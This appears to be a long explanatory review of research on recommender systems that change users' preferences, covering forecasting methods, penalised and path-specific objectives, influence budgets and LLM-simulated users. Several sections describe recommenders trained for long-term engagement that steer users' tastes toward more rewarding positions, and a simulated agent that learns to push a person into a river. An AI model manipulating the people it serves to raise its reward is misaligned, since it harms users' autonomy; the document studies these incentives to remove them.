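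In the long run, she learns all her tastes only if her experience keeps providing new information about every kind of item and about the differences between them. She can't do this if the feed eventually drops documentaries, or if it always serves two kinds of item together. She learns fastest when she tries each kind separately and equally often. Even then, the total squared error of her estimates is at least σ²n²/t on average, where n is the number of kinds, t is the number of sessions and σ (sigma) measures the random variation in her enjoyment. With ten kinds of item, σ = 1 and 1,000 sessions, it is at least 0.1. If the provider knows nothing about her tastes, the most effective way to slow her learning is to offer more of what she has most often consumed together, which in practice means popular items.

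If this is how people work, a fixed objective exists even when neither the platform nor the user can find it with the current feed. But the theory can't show that people work this way, because it assumes constant tastes, as does the model of the sleep reminders. Della Lena and colleagues also note that their numbers could equally stand for the qualities of the goods. And few people actually compute least squares. Still, the theory's prediction differs from that of acquired taste. Someone discovering a taste enjoys the clips equally on average from the first one, and only her expectations have to catch up, whereas the enjoyment of someone acquiring a taste starts low and rises.

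### Clicks aimed at the algorithm

All of this treats a click as a response to an item, but users also know that the system tracks what they do, and some of them click or hold back to influence what they see next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, whatever the person did, so differences in behaviour between groups could not come from differences in the recommendations.

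Half the participants believed they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half believed the study was about the music tastes of the general population. Before the second session, some participants also read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest read neither message. The group that read about likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as the group that read about listening time. Expecting personal recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure.

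Someone who reads that likes matter may press the button because it seems to be what the researchers want. Cen and colleagues considered this explanation and concluded that it wasn't the main cause. The effect of expecting recommendations is harder to explain that way, because it came from a description of the study's purpose, not a hint about which button to use. Nearly half of the participants also reported in a survey that they change their behavior on real platforms to influence their recommendations. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

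In this explanation, the user's tastes stay fixed, but her recorded behaviour is only valid for the algorithm she believed she was using. Suppose she hears in March that her video app now tracks watch time, and she starts skipping documentaries halfway through because she doesn't want a feed full of them. The platform's data suggest a falling interest in documentaries, though she enjoys them as much as ever. More data from the same app won't correct the error. MovieLens ratings may have the same problem. Aridor and colleagues argued that the site's users have every reason to rate films truthfully because this gets them better recommendations, but someone who wants to steer the recommendations has a reason to exaggerate.

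### Impulses that people don't endorse

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model people who, unlike strategic users who look ahead, act on impulse against what they want on reflection. They assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can see only their engagement. Even then, users in the model can spend a long time on the platform and get very little out of it, and changes to the platform can steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit.

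In an invented example, a user opens the app at 11 p.m. Compared with going to sleep, the first ten clips are worth 1 each to her, and every clip after that is worth −0.2. On reflection she would stop at ten, but each clip makes her want the next one. If she watches 60, her total is 10 − 10 = 0. If the platform finds clips that keep her watching 100, her total is 10 − 18 = −8, and she deletes the app. Until then, the platform records only success. More engagement is good for her if the platform gets it by raising the value of the first ten clips, but not if it does so by making it harder for her to stop.

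An impulse differs from a changed taste because it conflicts with what the person wants on reflection at that same time. If a researcher asked her in the morning, she would say she wants ten clips a night, and she would give the same answer in January and in June, even though her clicks rose from 10 to 60. A designer can use that answer as a fixed objective, but clicks alone can't determine whether it should count for more than her impulses. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, an older study of online DVD rentals that Kleinberg and his co-authors cite, found that customers kept highbrow films longer than lowbrow ones before returning them. They evidently wanted to have watched the highbrow films but kept putting them off.

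The "unmet demand" in the sleep-reminder experiment could be demand of this kind. Luo and colleagues measured how long people used the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and left the effect on users' welfare an open question. The campaign may have revealed a real preference for celebrities and games, or it may just as easily have given the system data on what keeps tired people on their phones.

### An experiment to separate the causes

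The studies above contain most of the parts of a better experiment. It would begin by randomly giving new users of a video app one of two feeds for six months, one mostly clips and the other mostly documentaries. Like the songs in Cen and colleagues' player, the feeds would not adapt to users' behaviour. Users would know this, so they would have no reason to click strategically. At the start, each user would say how much she expected to enjoy each kind of video.

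Everyone would then get the same menu for two weeks, with equal numbers of clips and documentaries, the same descriptions and no predicted ratings. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from the users. Before watching a video, users would rate how much they expected to enjoy it, and afterwards how much they actually enjoyed it. Since stating an expectation might pull the later rating towards it, only a random half of users should be asked the first question.

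Suppose the clips group chooses far more clips from this menu. If its members had only learned facts about particular clips, the difference between the groups should disappear when the clips on the menu are new to both. If they had discovered an existing taste, the documentaries group would expect to rate clips at 2 but would rate the first ones they watched at 7, like everybody else. If their taste had changed, the clips group would rate clips at 7 after watching them, and the documentaries group would rate the same clips at 2. To detect impulses, the experimenters could ask users in the morning to choose what they will watch that night, and compare those choices with what they pick at 11 p.m.

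After the two weeks, both groups would go back to the same ordinary mix of videos, and six months later the experimenters would repeat the common menu. If the groups still differed in how much they enjoyed the videos, that would be a lasting change in taste. If the difference had disappeared, it might have been boredom or a passing habit, or the ordinary mix might have changed both groups.

Ratings are hard to compare, because someone who has watched thousands of clips may mean something different by a 7 than someone who has watched ten. Researchers could check the ratings by asking people to give up money or time for one kind of video instead of the other. The results would be harder to interpret if the documentaries group rated its first clip 2 and its thirtieth 7. Its members might have acquired a taste during the test, or they might have needed thirty clips to learn to follow the jokes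 and would have liked the clips from the beginning had they understood them. The ratings would be the same in both cases, and whether a fixed objective existed all along would depend on which description we accept.

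## Predicting preference shifts before a system is deployed

An experiment like the one just described would take more than a year, and participants would have to use the feeds being tested for that long. A company replacing its recommender would rather know beforehand how the new one would change its users. It already has logs of what the old recommender showed people and what they chose. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to use such logs to predict induced preference shifts, which are the changes in preferences that a recommender policy causes.

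Jiang and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans, and the other modellers discussed so far wrote by hand the rule for how tastes change. Carroll and colleagues try to learn that rule from the logs.

### From choices to a belief about preferences

The logs hold each user's slates and choices in order. They don't hold preferences, so the method needs a link between what someone wants and what she picks. Carroll and colleagues assume that they know this link, which they call the choice model. It is the formula from the example of noisy clicks, with one addition:

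chance of choosing an item ∝ (the item's share of the slate) × e^(β × value)

A small transformer, the type of neural network that language models use, learns the rest. It takes the slates and choices so far and outputs a belief about the user's preferences at the next step, which is a probability for each set of preferences she might have. Nobody can check this belief directly, so the choice model converts it into a probability for each item on the next slate, and training adjusts the network to make the item the user chose more probable.

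The invented user opens a documentary rather than a clip 88% of the time with January's tastes and 12% of the time with June's. Suppose the network assigns a 70% probability to January's tastes and 30% to June's, and the next slate has one documentary and one clip. The predicted chance that she opens the documentary is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 65%. If she opens the clip, training pushes the network to give June's tastes more weight after histories like hers. To predict well across thousands of users, the network has to learn how earlier slates affect later choices.

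Different beliefs can lead to the same predictions. If the network splits its belief evenly between January's tastes and June's, it predicts a 50% chance that she chooses the documentary, but it would predict the same if it were certain that she values the two equally. Different slates can distinguish these beliefs. With nine clips for every documentary, the first belief predicts a documentary about 23% of the time and the second predicts 10%. Logs in which every slate looks alike are therefore much less useful. Carroll and colleagues accept that the correct belief may be impossible to identify, but say this caused no problems in their tests, where the network had to express each belief as a blend of bell-shaped curves.

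### Simulating the new recommender

With a trained network, the company can try out a policy that no user has met:

1. The network reads a user's real history and outputs a belief about her next preferences.
2. The new policy picks a slate, given the same history.
3. The program draws a choice at random, using the probabilities that the belief and the choice model give.
4. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history as if they had happened, and returns to step 1.

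The loop runs up to whatever future step the company wants to forecast. Each run goes differently because the choices are random, so the program repeats the loop many times and averages the network's probabilities at each step. If 600 of 1,000 runs ended with all the probability on her June tastes and 400 with all of it on her January tastes, the forecast would be a 60% chance that the new feed leaves her with her June tastes. Doing this for every user gives a forecast for the population.

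A forecast that starts from users' current preferences can miss a new policy's effect, because the old recommender may have already changed those preferences. If it has pushed users to an extreme, a new policy that keeps them there will appear to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues therefore also estimate what a user's preferences would have been if she had used the new policy from the start. One network learns to infer her initial preferences from her later choices, and another simulates the new policy from that estimate. This method recovers her initial preferences but not the rest of her state of mind, such as what she expected the feed to show her.

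### The best possible forecast

To judge a forecast, we need to know how good it could have been. For this, Carroll and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes step by step and affects what an observer sees. Here the hidden state is the user's preferences plus anything else that shapes her long-term behaviour, and the observer sees slates and choices. The model is "non-homogeneous" because the way the state changes depends on the slate, which differs from step to step.

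Someone who knows the rule for these changes can calculate the correct belief exactly. If the belief again starts at 70% on January's tastes and 30% on June's, and the user opens the clip, each weight is multiplied by the probability of that choice under those tastes. This gives 0.7 × 0.12 for January's and 0.3 × 0.88 for June's, which become 24% and 76% when rescaled to add up to 1. If each step also has a 10% chance of turning January's tastes into June's and no chance of the reverse, the belief about the next step is 22% and 78%. The calculation repeats with each new choice.

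No method can do better on average than the benchmark with the same logs. Carroll and colleagues gave the benchmark the true rule, the equivalent of the 10% here, while the transformer had to learn it from the logs. The difference between their errors is the accuracy lost by having to learn the rule.

### A test world on a circle

In the test, each simulated user's preference and each item is a direction on a circle, which the program divides into 36 steps of 10 degrees. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Users' initial preferences are centered near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

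Users' preferences then change according to a version of the theory of chosen preferences, in which preferences depend on the feed that users expect. Users expect to see even more of whatever is already common. To calculate the expected feed, the program cubes each item's share of the current slate and rescales the results to total 100%, so a user who sees 60% clips and 40% documentaries expects 77% clips in future.

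Carroll and colleagues also made β depend on a user's position on the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. Users near a peak choose more consistently, so they get more value from the same slate. A user choosing from an even mix of everything would get an average value of about 0.45 per choice at 80 degrees and about 0.86 at 270. Both positions attract users, but a recommender gets more reward from users at 270 degrees, which is much further from where they start.

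When users got an even mix, most of them drifted to the nearer attractor. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove them to the other one, and a myopic recommender did the same less strongly. The simulation implements Russell's argument. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive to shift preferences, and not every real setting will have that incentive.

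The logs contained 10,000 sequences of ten steps, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. In half of the sequences, every slate concentrated on one randomly chosen kind of content. In the other half, the recommender showed an even mix 80% of the time and a concentrated slate otherwise. The new recommenders that Carroll and colleagues trained could choose from only six slates, each centred on a different direction.

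### How close the predictions came

On the 2,500 test sequences, the network predicted users' next preferences about as well as the benchmark did. Carroll and colleagues then gave it a wrong choice model, in which β varied around the circle differently than it did for the simulated users. The predictions stayed close to the benchmark, though they got worse when the choice model was further off. A wrong choice model also made the network worse at predicting choices, which, unlike preferences, appear in real logs. A company could therefore compare several choice models and keep the one that predicts choices best.

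The network that worked backwards to estimate users' initial preferences also came close to the benchmark. The one that estimated how each user would have changed under a different policy did somewhat worse.

In another test, Carroll and colleagues used the network to predict the effects of a recommender that always shows the even mix, which is their stand-in for having no recommender. They had no logs from this recommender. They simulated 1,000 users from scratch, and the predicted spread of preferences over time looked much like that of 1,000 "true" users.

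The test was easier than it sounds, though. In half of the logged sequences, each slate had an 80% chance of being the even mix, so about 11% of those sequences would have contained only even mixes. The 7,500 training sequences would therefore have included roughly 400 that exactly matched what the supposedly unseen recommender would produce. The comparison also covered only the population as a whole, where errors about individual users can cancel out.

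The results for recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are less reassuring. One trained on the true users earned a total engagement of 7.49 per user, but the learned model estimated 5.58, a quarter too low. For one trained on the model's own simulated users, the estimate was 6.49 and the true figure was 6.40. The recommender trained on true users probably influenced people in ways that the model had not learned from the logs. A company that trains its recommender on live users would have the same problem.

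### What fails outside the simulation

On a real platform, only the predicted choices can be checked. Suppose a user choosing between one documentary and one clip used to pick the documentary 88% of the time and now picks it 73% of the time. If β is fixed at 0.5, the difference between the values she places on them has halved from 4 to 2. But if β has halved to 0.25, her values haven't changed and she is choosing more carelessly. The formula contains only the product of β and the values, so both explanations predict all her choices equally well. Any conclusion about whether her tastes have changed therefore depends entirely on what the choice model assumes about her. The model would also infer the wrong values for the people in the previous section who clicked on impulse or to steer the algorithm.

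Carroll and colleagues considered learning the choice model as well, but the standard algorithm assumes that the hidden state changes linearly and that its size is known. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) presents a method that learns the choice model and the preferences together, because methods that assume a choice model recover preferences accurately only if the assumption is right. This would help if the formula had the wrong shape, but it couldn't tell carelessness from a change in taste in the example above, since no method can separate two explanations that predict the same choices.

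*Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (2024) proves that hidden preferences can be recovered under certain assumptions, but only up to an invertible transformation. Each estimated preference is then an unknown function of the true one, so an analyst could see that a taste had changed without knowing by how much, or even in which direction. The proof also requires varied data on users' social networks, with 21 different network structures for ten hidden preferences.

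New policies also lead to histories that nobody has recorded. The simulation adds its own simulated choices to the history and predicts from them, so early mistakes can grow. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will cover many different past policies, which would help. But if no past recommender ever showed anyone fifty clips in a row, the logs contain no data on how people react to the fiftieth. Short logs are also a problem, because a log of only ten plays of the overplayed song would end well before the listener got sick of it.

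A company could avoid the choice model by predicting only behaviour. Carroll and colleagues object that this approach no longer estimates the underlying preferences. *Constructive Alignment* offers the compromise of comparing the actions that people's preferences lead to in a fixed decision context. For example, a platform could predict what users would pick from the same menu after six months on each of two feeds, then check the prediction on a small randomised group.

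The menu has to be the same because feeds can narrow even if nobody's tastes change. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach simulated users who pick at random from 30 recommendations and nearly always give their pick a high rating. These users have no tastes to shift, yet with some algorithms the recommendations became less diverse and favoured popular items more over time.

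*Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) describes a model that learns a representation of each user's preferences from real logs of data on books. When a reader's choices moved between categories, for instance away from children's books, the representation moved by a similar amount. The model therefore follows changes in behaviour, but the comparison is with the readers' own choices, so it can't show that their tastes changed. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), that work is also mainly about shifts with external causes, while a company about to release a recommender needs to know about the shifts the recommender would cause.

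### Simulated users built on language models

Many newer simulators use a language model to play the user, predicting what a person would choose from a slate based on a description of that person. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), the model first writes a profile of a real user's interests, habits and reasons for buying, based on her history. During the simulation, a second profile records how her preferences seem to be changing, while the original stays as an anchor. How far her tastes can move therefore depends on what the model writes and how much weight it gives the anchor, which nobody has learned from data on real changes in taste.

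The *SimUSER* team (2025) had 50 simulated users scroll through a film site that recommended only action and horror films. After 5, 20 and 50 pages, the simulated users rated 500 randomly chosen films. They tended to rate the two genres higher as they scrolled, especially after more than 20 pages, and to rate very different genres lower. The team sees this as a successful imitation of the mere-exposure effect, though they say it needs more validation. But the language model behind the simulated users was probably trained on many psychology texts and may be reproducing the effect from them. Real viewers might instead be sick of horror after 50 pages, as Knight's model of familiarity suggests, and the simulation can't settle which would happen.

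Designers usually assume that a trait in a simulated user's description, such as how active she is, will affect only how long she browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that in simulation such traits also affect preferences, which distorts evaluations based on satisfaction. If a new feed made simulated users more active, it could appear to have changed their tastes as well.

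Companies can check simulators against A/B tests, live experiments that randomly give some users the old version of a product and others the new one. Benomar and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, built simulated users at Amazon from anonymised records of real behaviour. Their best configuration predicted the direction of the effect correctly 75–80% of the time on 40 past tests. If they chose that configuration using the same 40 tests, the figure is probably too high. If most of the tests came out in the same direction, always guessing that direction would also have done well.

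*UserArena* (2026) describes a test of whether simulators predict the size of a real effect. The researchers took one A/B test of two ranking policies for shopping, ran the same policies on 10,000 simulated users, and compared the simulated change in click-through rate with the real one. The best simulator, OPTD, reproduced 71% of the real change. Five others reproduced between 0.4% and 30%, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, general-purpose models from OpenAI, overestimated it.

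Simulating more users would not fix these errors. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) distinguishes the effect a simulator shows in a sample from the effect it would show across all eligible customers. A larger sample brings the first closer to the second, but the second can still differ from the effect on real people. The paper also defines a persona as a set of features that don't depend on which version of the product a user gets. This makes sense for testing an advert, but it means a persona can't include a change in taste that the product causes.

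Simulated users are also too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators on the same kind of tasks with an AI agent. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, gave more positive feedback and showed little realistic frustration. The tasks did not involve recommender systems, but a simulated viewer that rarely gets annoyed is unlikely to predict when real viewers will tire of a feed or delete the app.

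The A/B comparisons concern how people respond to a new version of a product, and those responses can change even if people's preferences don't. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of the field, says a simulator can be judged partly by how well it matches real causal responses, but it lists drift as something designers should be able to steer. If designers set the drift, a simulator can show what would follow from a given change in taste, but it can't predict whether that change will happen.

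A stricter test could use an experiment that has already ended. Spotify has records from before, during and after its podcast trial. Researchers could give a simulator only the records from before the trial and use it to predict how much people's listening narrowed and how quickly the effect faded.

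## Penalising unwanted preference shifts

A company that can forecast how a new recommender will change users' tastes still has to decide which changes are unwelcome. It can't rely on engagement figures, because a recommender that replaced all of a user's preferences would score well as long as she kept clicking. Listing the bad changes is also hard, because the same change can have different causes. Someone who gives up documentaries for short clips may be losing the ability to concentrate, or she may have started a demanding job and want to laugh in the evening.

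In the 2022 work that introduced the forecasting method, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way round this problem. Designers choose a few preference changes they trust, called safe shifts, and measure how far the changes a recommender causes depart from them. A large departure isn't necessarily harmful, but it is a reason to investigate the recommender or penalise it during training.

### Measuring the departure

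The measure compares two versions of the same user. One has used the recommender and has the preferences it induced, and the other has undergone the safe shift instead. The calculation values the items that the real user chose from both points of view:

D = sum over all steps of (value of the chosen item under induced preferences − value of the same item under safe-shift preferences)

Suppose the invented user picks ten clips in June. She values each at 7 but would have valued each at 2 with her January preferences. If the January preferences are the safe ones, D is 10 × (7 − 2) = 50.

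D doesn't behave like a distance, though Carroll and colleagues call it one. It is negative when the user values her choices less than she would have after the safe shift. It also leaves out changes in her taste for things she doesn't choose, so a feed could make her dislike opera without raising D if she never chose any. They say designers could easily substitute another measure.

Carroll and colleagues judge preference shifts against two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences. They describe this baseline as very crude, since people change their minds for many reasons. The second is what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes a user would go through if she could see and take in everything on the platform, rather than only a small, biased slate. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so Carroll and colleagues use the preferences she would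 develop with a recommender that shows items at random.

### The penalised objective

The new training objective is engagement minus a multiple of each D:

engagement − ν₁ × D(initial) − ν₂ × D(natural)

Here ν₁ and ν₂ (nu) set how heavily each departure counts. The objective becomes simpler if we look at one step. Let a be the value of the chosen item by the user's current preferences, b its value by her initial preferences and c its value by her natural-shift preferences. Then

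a − ν₁(a − b) − ν₂(a − c) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)a + ν₁b + ν₂c

So the penalty amounts to scoring every choice three times and taking a weighted sum of the scores. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three scores equally (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3).

Suppose that in January a user values documentaries at 6 and clips at 2. A feed of clips would leave her valuing clips at 7, while a feed of documentaries would leave her valuing documentaries at 6. After a random feed, she would value documentaries at 5 and clips at 3. By engagement alone, clips win by 7 to 6. With the penalty, the score also includes her January value and her value after the random feed. Each clip then scores 7 + 2 + 3 = 12 and each documentary scores 6 + 6 + 5 = 17, so documentaries win.

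### What the penalty did in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested this in their simulated world, where preferences and items are directions on a circle and each choice is worth at most 1 to the user. They trained recommenders with long-horizon reinforcement learning, either on the true simulated users or on the simulator learned from logs. The table gives average totals over 1,000 runs. The scores come from the true users except in the last row, which shows what a company would have estimated from the learned model.

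| | True users, no penalty | True users, penalty | Learned simulator, no penalty | Learned simulator, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement (value by current preferences) | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Value by initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Value by natural-shift preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |
| Sum of the three | 6.33 | 16.05 | 3.36 | 15.52 |
| Sum as the learned model estimated it | 8.91 | 14.87 | 7.17 | 15.15 |

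Without the penalty, the recommender trained on true users got the most engagement, but its recommendations had no overall value by those users' initial preferences, and negative value by the preferences they would have had with a random feed. D was 7.57 for the initial preferences and 8.58 for the random-feed preferences. The penalty reduced these to −0.93 and 0.71. The negative figure means that users ended up valuing their choices a little less than they would have at the start.

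Engagement fell by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call "slightly lower engagement". But Pinterest and Kuaishou report gains of a fraction of a percent as successes, so neither seems likely to accept such a loss.

The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because training with the penalty maximises that same sum. The rise shows that the training worked, but whether users are better off depends on whether the sum is a good measure of their interests. The comparison also leaves out the random feed, so we can't tell how much of the gain a company could have had by using a random feed instead of the recommender. A myopic recommender trained with the same penalty reached 12.90, and Carroll and colleagues describe its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary because it optimised the three scores only one step at a time.

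A company would probably have to train on a learned simulator, since experimenting on real users with an unfinished recommender is expensive and risky. Training on the simulator lowered the penalised recommender's sum only slightly, from 16.05 to 15.52. Without the penalty, the recommender trained on the simulator did worse on all three measures than the one trained on true users.

The learned model greatly overestimated the value of the unpenalised recommenders. For the one trained on the simulator, it estimated the value by natural-shift preferences at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. It correctly ranked the penalised recommenders well above the unpenalised ones but reversed the order of the two penalised ones, although Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the estimates kept the recommenders in the right order. The estimates were therefore accurate enough to detect a large difference,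 but not to choose between similar recommenders.

### Objections to the penalty

A random feed is still a recommender, and in this simulation it moved most users to a new position on the circle. On a real platform, what counts as random also depends on the catalogue. If 60% of uploaded videos are clips, a random feed will be 60% clips, and people may adapt their tastes to that. Creators may be uploading so many clips because the old recommender promoted them. Carroll and colleagues present the random feed only as an approximation of having no recommender, though it does remove the recommender's ability to steer users. It is also unrealistic, since few people would use most video apps for long if the videos were random.

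The penalty also can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose a user values clips at 6 and documentaries at 2, wishes it were the other way round, and asks the platform for help. After a few months of documentaries she would value them at 7, whereas a random feed would leave her preferences unchanged. Each documentary would score 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 and each clip 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, so the penalised recommender would keep showing her clips.

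Ashton and Franklin (2022) make this objection in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They find the reasoning behind the penalty promising but the execution lacking, because some users welcome the changes that a recommender causes. They argue that whether a change is welcome depends on the user's meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about her own preferences. For example, a person can enjoy a film and wish she didn't. Ashton and Franklin mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, so a system could learn them and use them as a guide.

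No list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so Carroll and colleagues accept, for the sake of caution, that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders. A designer could add to the list the change requested by the user who asked for documentaries, but would need to know what she asked for, which is Ashton and Franklin's point.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone could ask her permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show her what it has inferred, for instance that she likes 1970s musicals, and let her correct it. They admit that a recommender could get round this by changing the user's meta-preferences. Asking permission is also difficult because a single clip hardly changes anybody's tastes. The system would have to ask about months of recommendations, and few people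 could picture what they were agreeing to.

The weights are also value judgements. In the example where documentaries beat clips by 17 to 12, suppose the designer gives the two safe-shift scores a weight of w each instead of 1. Clips now score 7 + 5w and documentaries 6 + 11w, so clips win whenever w is below 1/6. The designer can't tell from the user's data whether w should be 1 or 0.1. Carroll and colleagues argue that they are hedging between several reasonable definitions of value, and that setting the weights to zero, as current systems do, is already a choice. This is a good argument for a positive weight, but it doesn't help the designer pick the number, and they report results only for equal weights.

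Finally, keeping someone's preferences where they started is also a form of influence. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a man who starts out believing conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, the recommender that best serves his initial preferences will show him conspiracy theories until he believes them again. Their 2022 proposal has less of this problem because initial preferences are only one of its three scores, and they say they don't want a system that actively stops people's preferences from changing. The natural-shift score allows change, but only in the ways people would have changed anyway.

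### Removing the reward for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing any reward the system would get through a change in users' preferences, rather than penalising the change itself.

They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, and a person's political beliefs are one of their examples. For a recommender, the delicate part is the user's preferences. The calculation goes as follows:

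1. The designers choose a default, such as recommending at random.
2. They estimate what the user's preferences would be at each later step under the default.
3. They score each possible recommendation by the reward it would lead to if her later preferences were the ones from step 2, whatever it would really do to them.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans' diagram, this removes the arrow from the recommendation to the user's hidden opinions. In the earlier example, a recommender loses 150 points by showing 100 clips. An ordinary long-horizon recommender recovers those points over the next 150 clips because the user's tastes have changed. If the default leaves the user with January's tastes, the path-specific score for every later clip is still 2, against 6 for a documentary, so the recommender never recovers the loss and has no incentive to start showing clips.

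The system can still respond to changes that it didn't seek. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path beside a river. Ordinary training teaches the program to push the person into the river. With a path-specific objective, it takes the long way round, because the calculation assumes that the person stays on the path. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender would start serving clips to someone who came to love them because of a friend, but also to someone who came to love them as an accidental result of its own feed.

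Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, in which selecting the most accurate recommenders made users' interests drift faster. They treated interests as delicate but not loyalty, because they thought a site may fairly win people's loyalty by serving them well. Their runs had ten types of user, ten types of article and 2,000 steps. In each selection round, they scored the recommenders as if users had interests other than their actual ones. One version used users' initial interests, another used the interests they would have had with random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more of a favourite at every step.

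All three reduced the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Context swapping, which had already failed in this simulation, slowed learning and drift at the start but led to more drift in the end.

The users' interests still drifted. In this simulation people always become more interested in what they see, so an accurate recommender changes their interests by showing them what they already like, and even one that chose at random caused some drift. Removing the incentive is enough only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives any amount of careless handling.

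They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove. The X experiment is some evidence against stability, since several weeks of a ranked feed moved opinions on a few issues, and nobody has shown that X's algorithm was rewarded for moving them. Tastes in videos may be even less stable. If they are, path-specific objectives would address the deliberate influence in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation but not shifts that are by-products.

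Carroll and colleagues' penalty partly serves the same purpose, because two of its three scores also use preferences that the recommender can't change. But the third score is ordinary engagement, so the recommender can still raise its total by changing the user if engagement rises by more than the other two scores fall. In return, the penalty also lowers a recommender's score for harmful side effects, as long as they show up in D and the system plans far enough ahead to predict them.

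Path-specific objectives require designers to draw a causal diagram, decide which parts of a person are delicate, observe those parts at least roughly and predict how they would develop under the default. No experiment can measure the score for more than one step ahead, because it would have to observe a user who has had months of the new feed but has the tastes she would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues could calculate it because they worked in a simulation, where the rules for how users change are known.

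### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit instead of a penalty. The designers pick a baseline policy and compare the user's expected preferences under the new policy with her expected preferences under the baseline at the same moment. With d as a measure of distance between two sets of preferences, the difference at step t is

Δ(t) = d(expected preferences at t under the new policy, expected preferences at t under the baseline)

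The designers then allow a policy only if the sum of the Δ(t) stays within a budget B and no single Δ(t) exceeds a cap δ_max. The baseline can depend on the system's purpose. For many systems it might be minimal intervention, but for a teaching program it might be a human tutor, who also changes what pupils care about.

Suppose d adds up the differences in the values of documentaries and clips, the cap is 2 and the budget is 12. In February a new feed changes the user's values for documentaries and clips from 6 and 2 to 5 and 3. Under the baseline, they would have stayed the same. Δ is 1 + 1 = 2, which the cap allows. But if her values stay at 5 and 3, each month adds another 2 to the total, and the budget runs out after six months, although her tastes changed only once. Under this rule, any lasting change eventually uses up a fixed budget.

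The cap also fails to limit the speed of change, which is its purpose in *Constructive Alignment*, because Δ compares the user with the baseline and not with herself a step earlier. A jump of 2 overnight is within the cap, while a drift of 0.1 a month eventually exceeds it. To limit speed, designers would need to cap how much Δ can grow from one step to the next. Comparing expected preferences also hides changes that cancel out. If a feed is equally likely to push a centrist to the left or right, her expected position stays in the middle and Δ is zero.

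One clear advantage of a limit over a penalty is that it rules out large shifts, however much they would raise engagement. With a penalty, a big enough gain in engagement can outweigh any shift. Within the limit, though, shifts are not penalised, so a long-horizon recommender would have an incentive to use its whole allowance on whichever change in the user raised engagement most.

*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that it leaves much undecided, including the distance measure, the baseline and the size of both limits. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when people's existing preferences are part of the harm, as with addiction. It reports no experiments.

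### What a live test would need

| Remedy | What designers must estimate about users | What designers must choose | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised objective | Current, initial and random-feed preferences at every step | Safe shifts and weights | Simulated users |
| Path-specific objective | Preferences under the default, and how they affect later reward | What is delicate, and the default | Simulated users |
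| Influence budget | Expected preferences under the new policy and the baseline | Distance, baseline, budget and cap | Nothing yet |
| Asking permission | How recommendations will change a user, and what she thinks of that | When and what to ask | Nothing yet |

None of these proposals included a trial on a live platform. Facebook did test a cruder, related method on real users by lowering the scores of borderline videos. The method needed only the share of such videos in each user's viewing, not an estimate of anyone's preferences. But Facebook had already decided to discourage that type of content, so the test avoided the problem that safe shifts are meant to solve.

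A platform could test the penalty by randomly assigning users to the ordinary recommender, a penalised one or a random feed, then offering all three groups the same menu after six months and asking them to rate what they pick. The random-feed group would provide a baseline for natural preference shifts without a model. But many people in that group would probably stop using the app, and those who stayed would be unusually fond of it or patient. The platform would need to pay those who left to come back for the final menu, as the X researchers paid their participants to return for the second survey.

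## Which of a user's changing preferences should count

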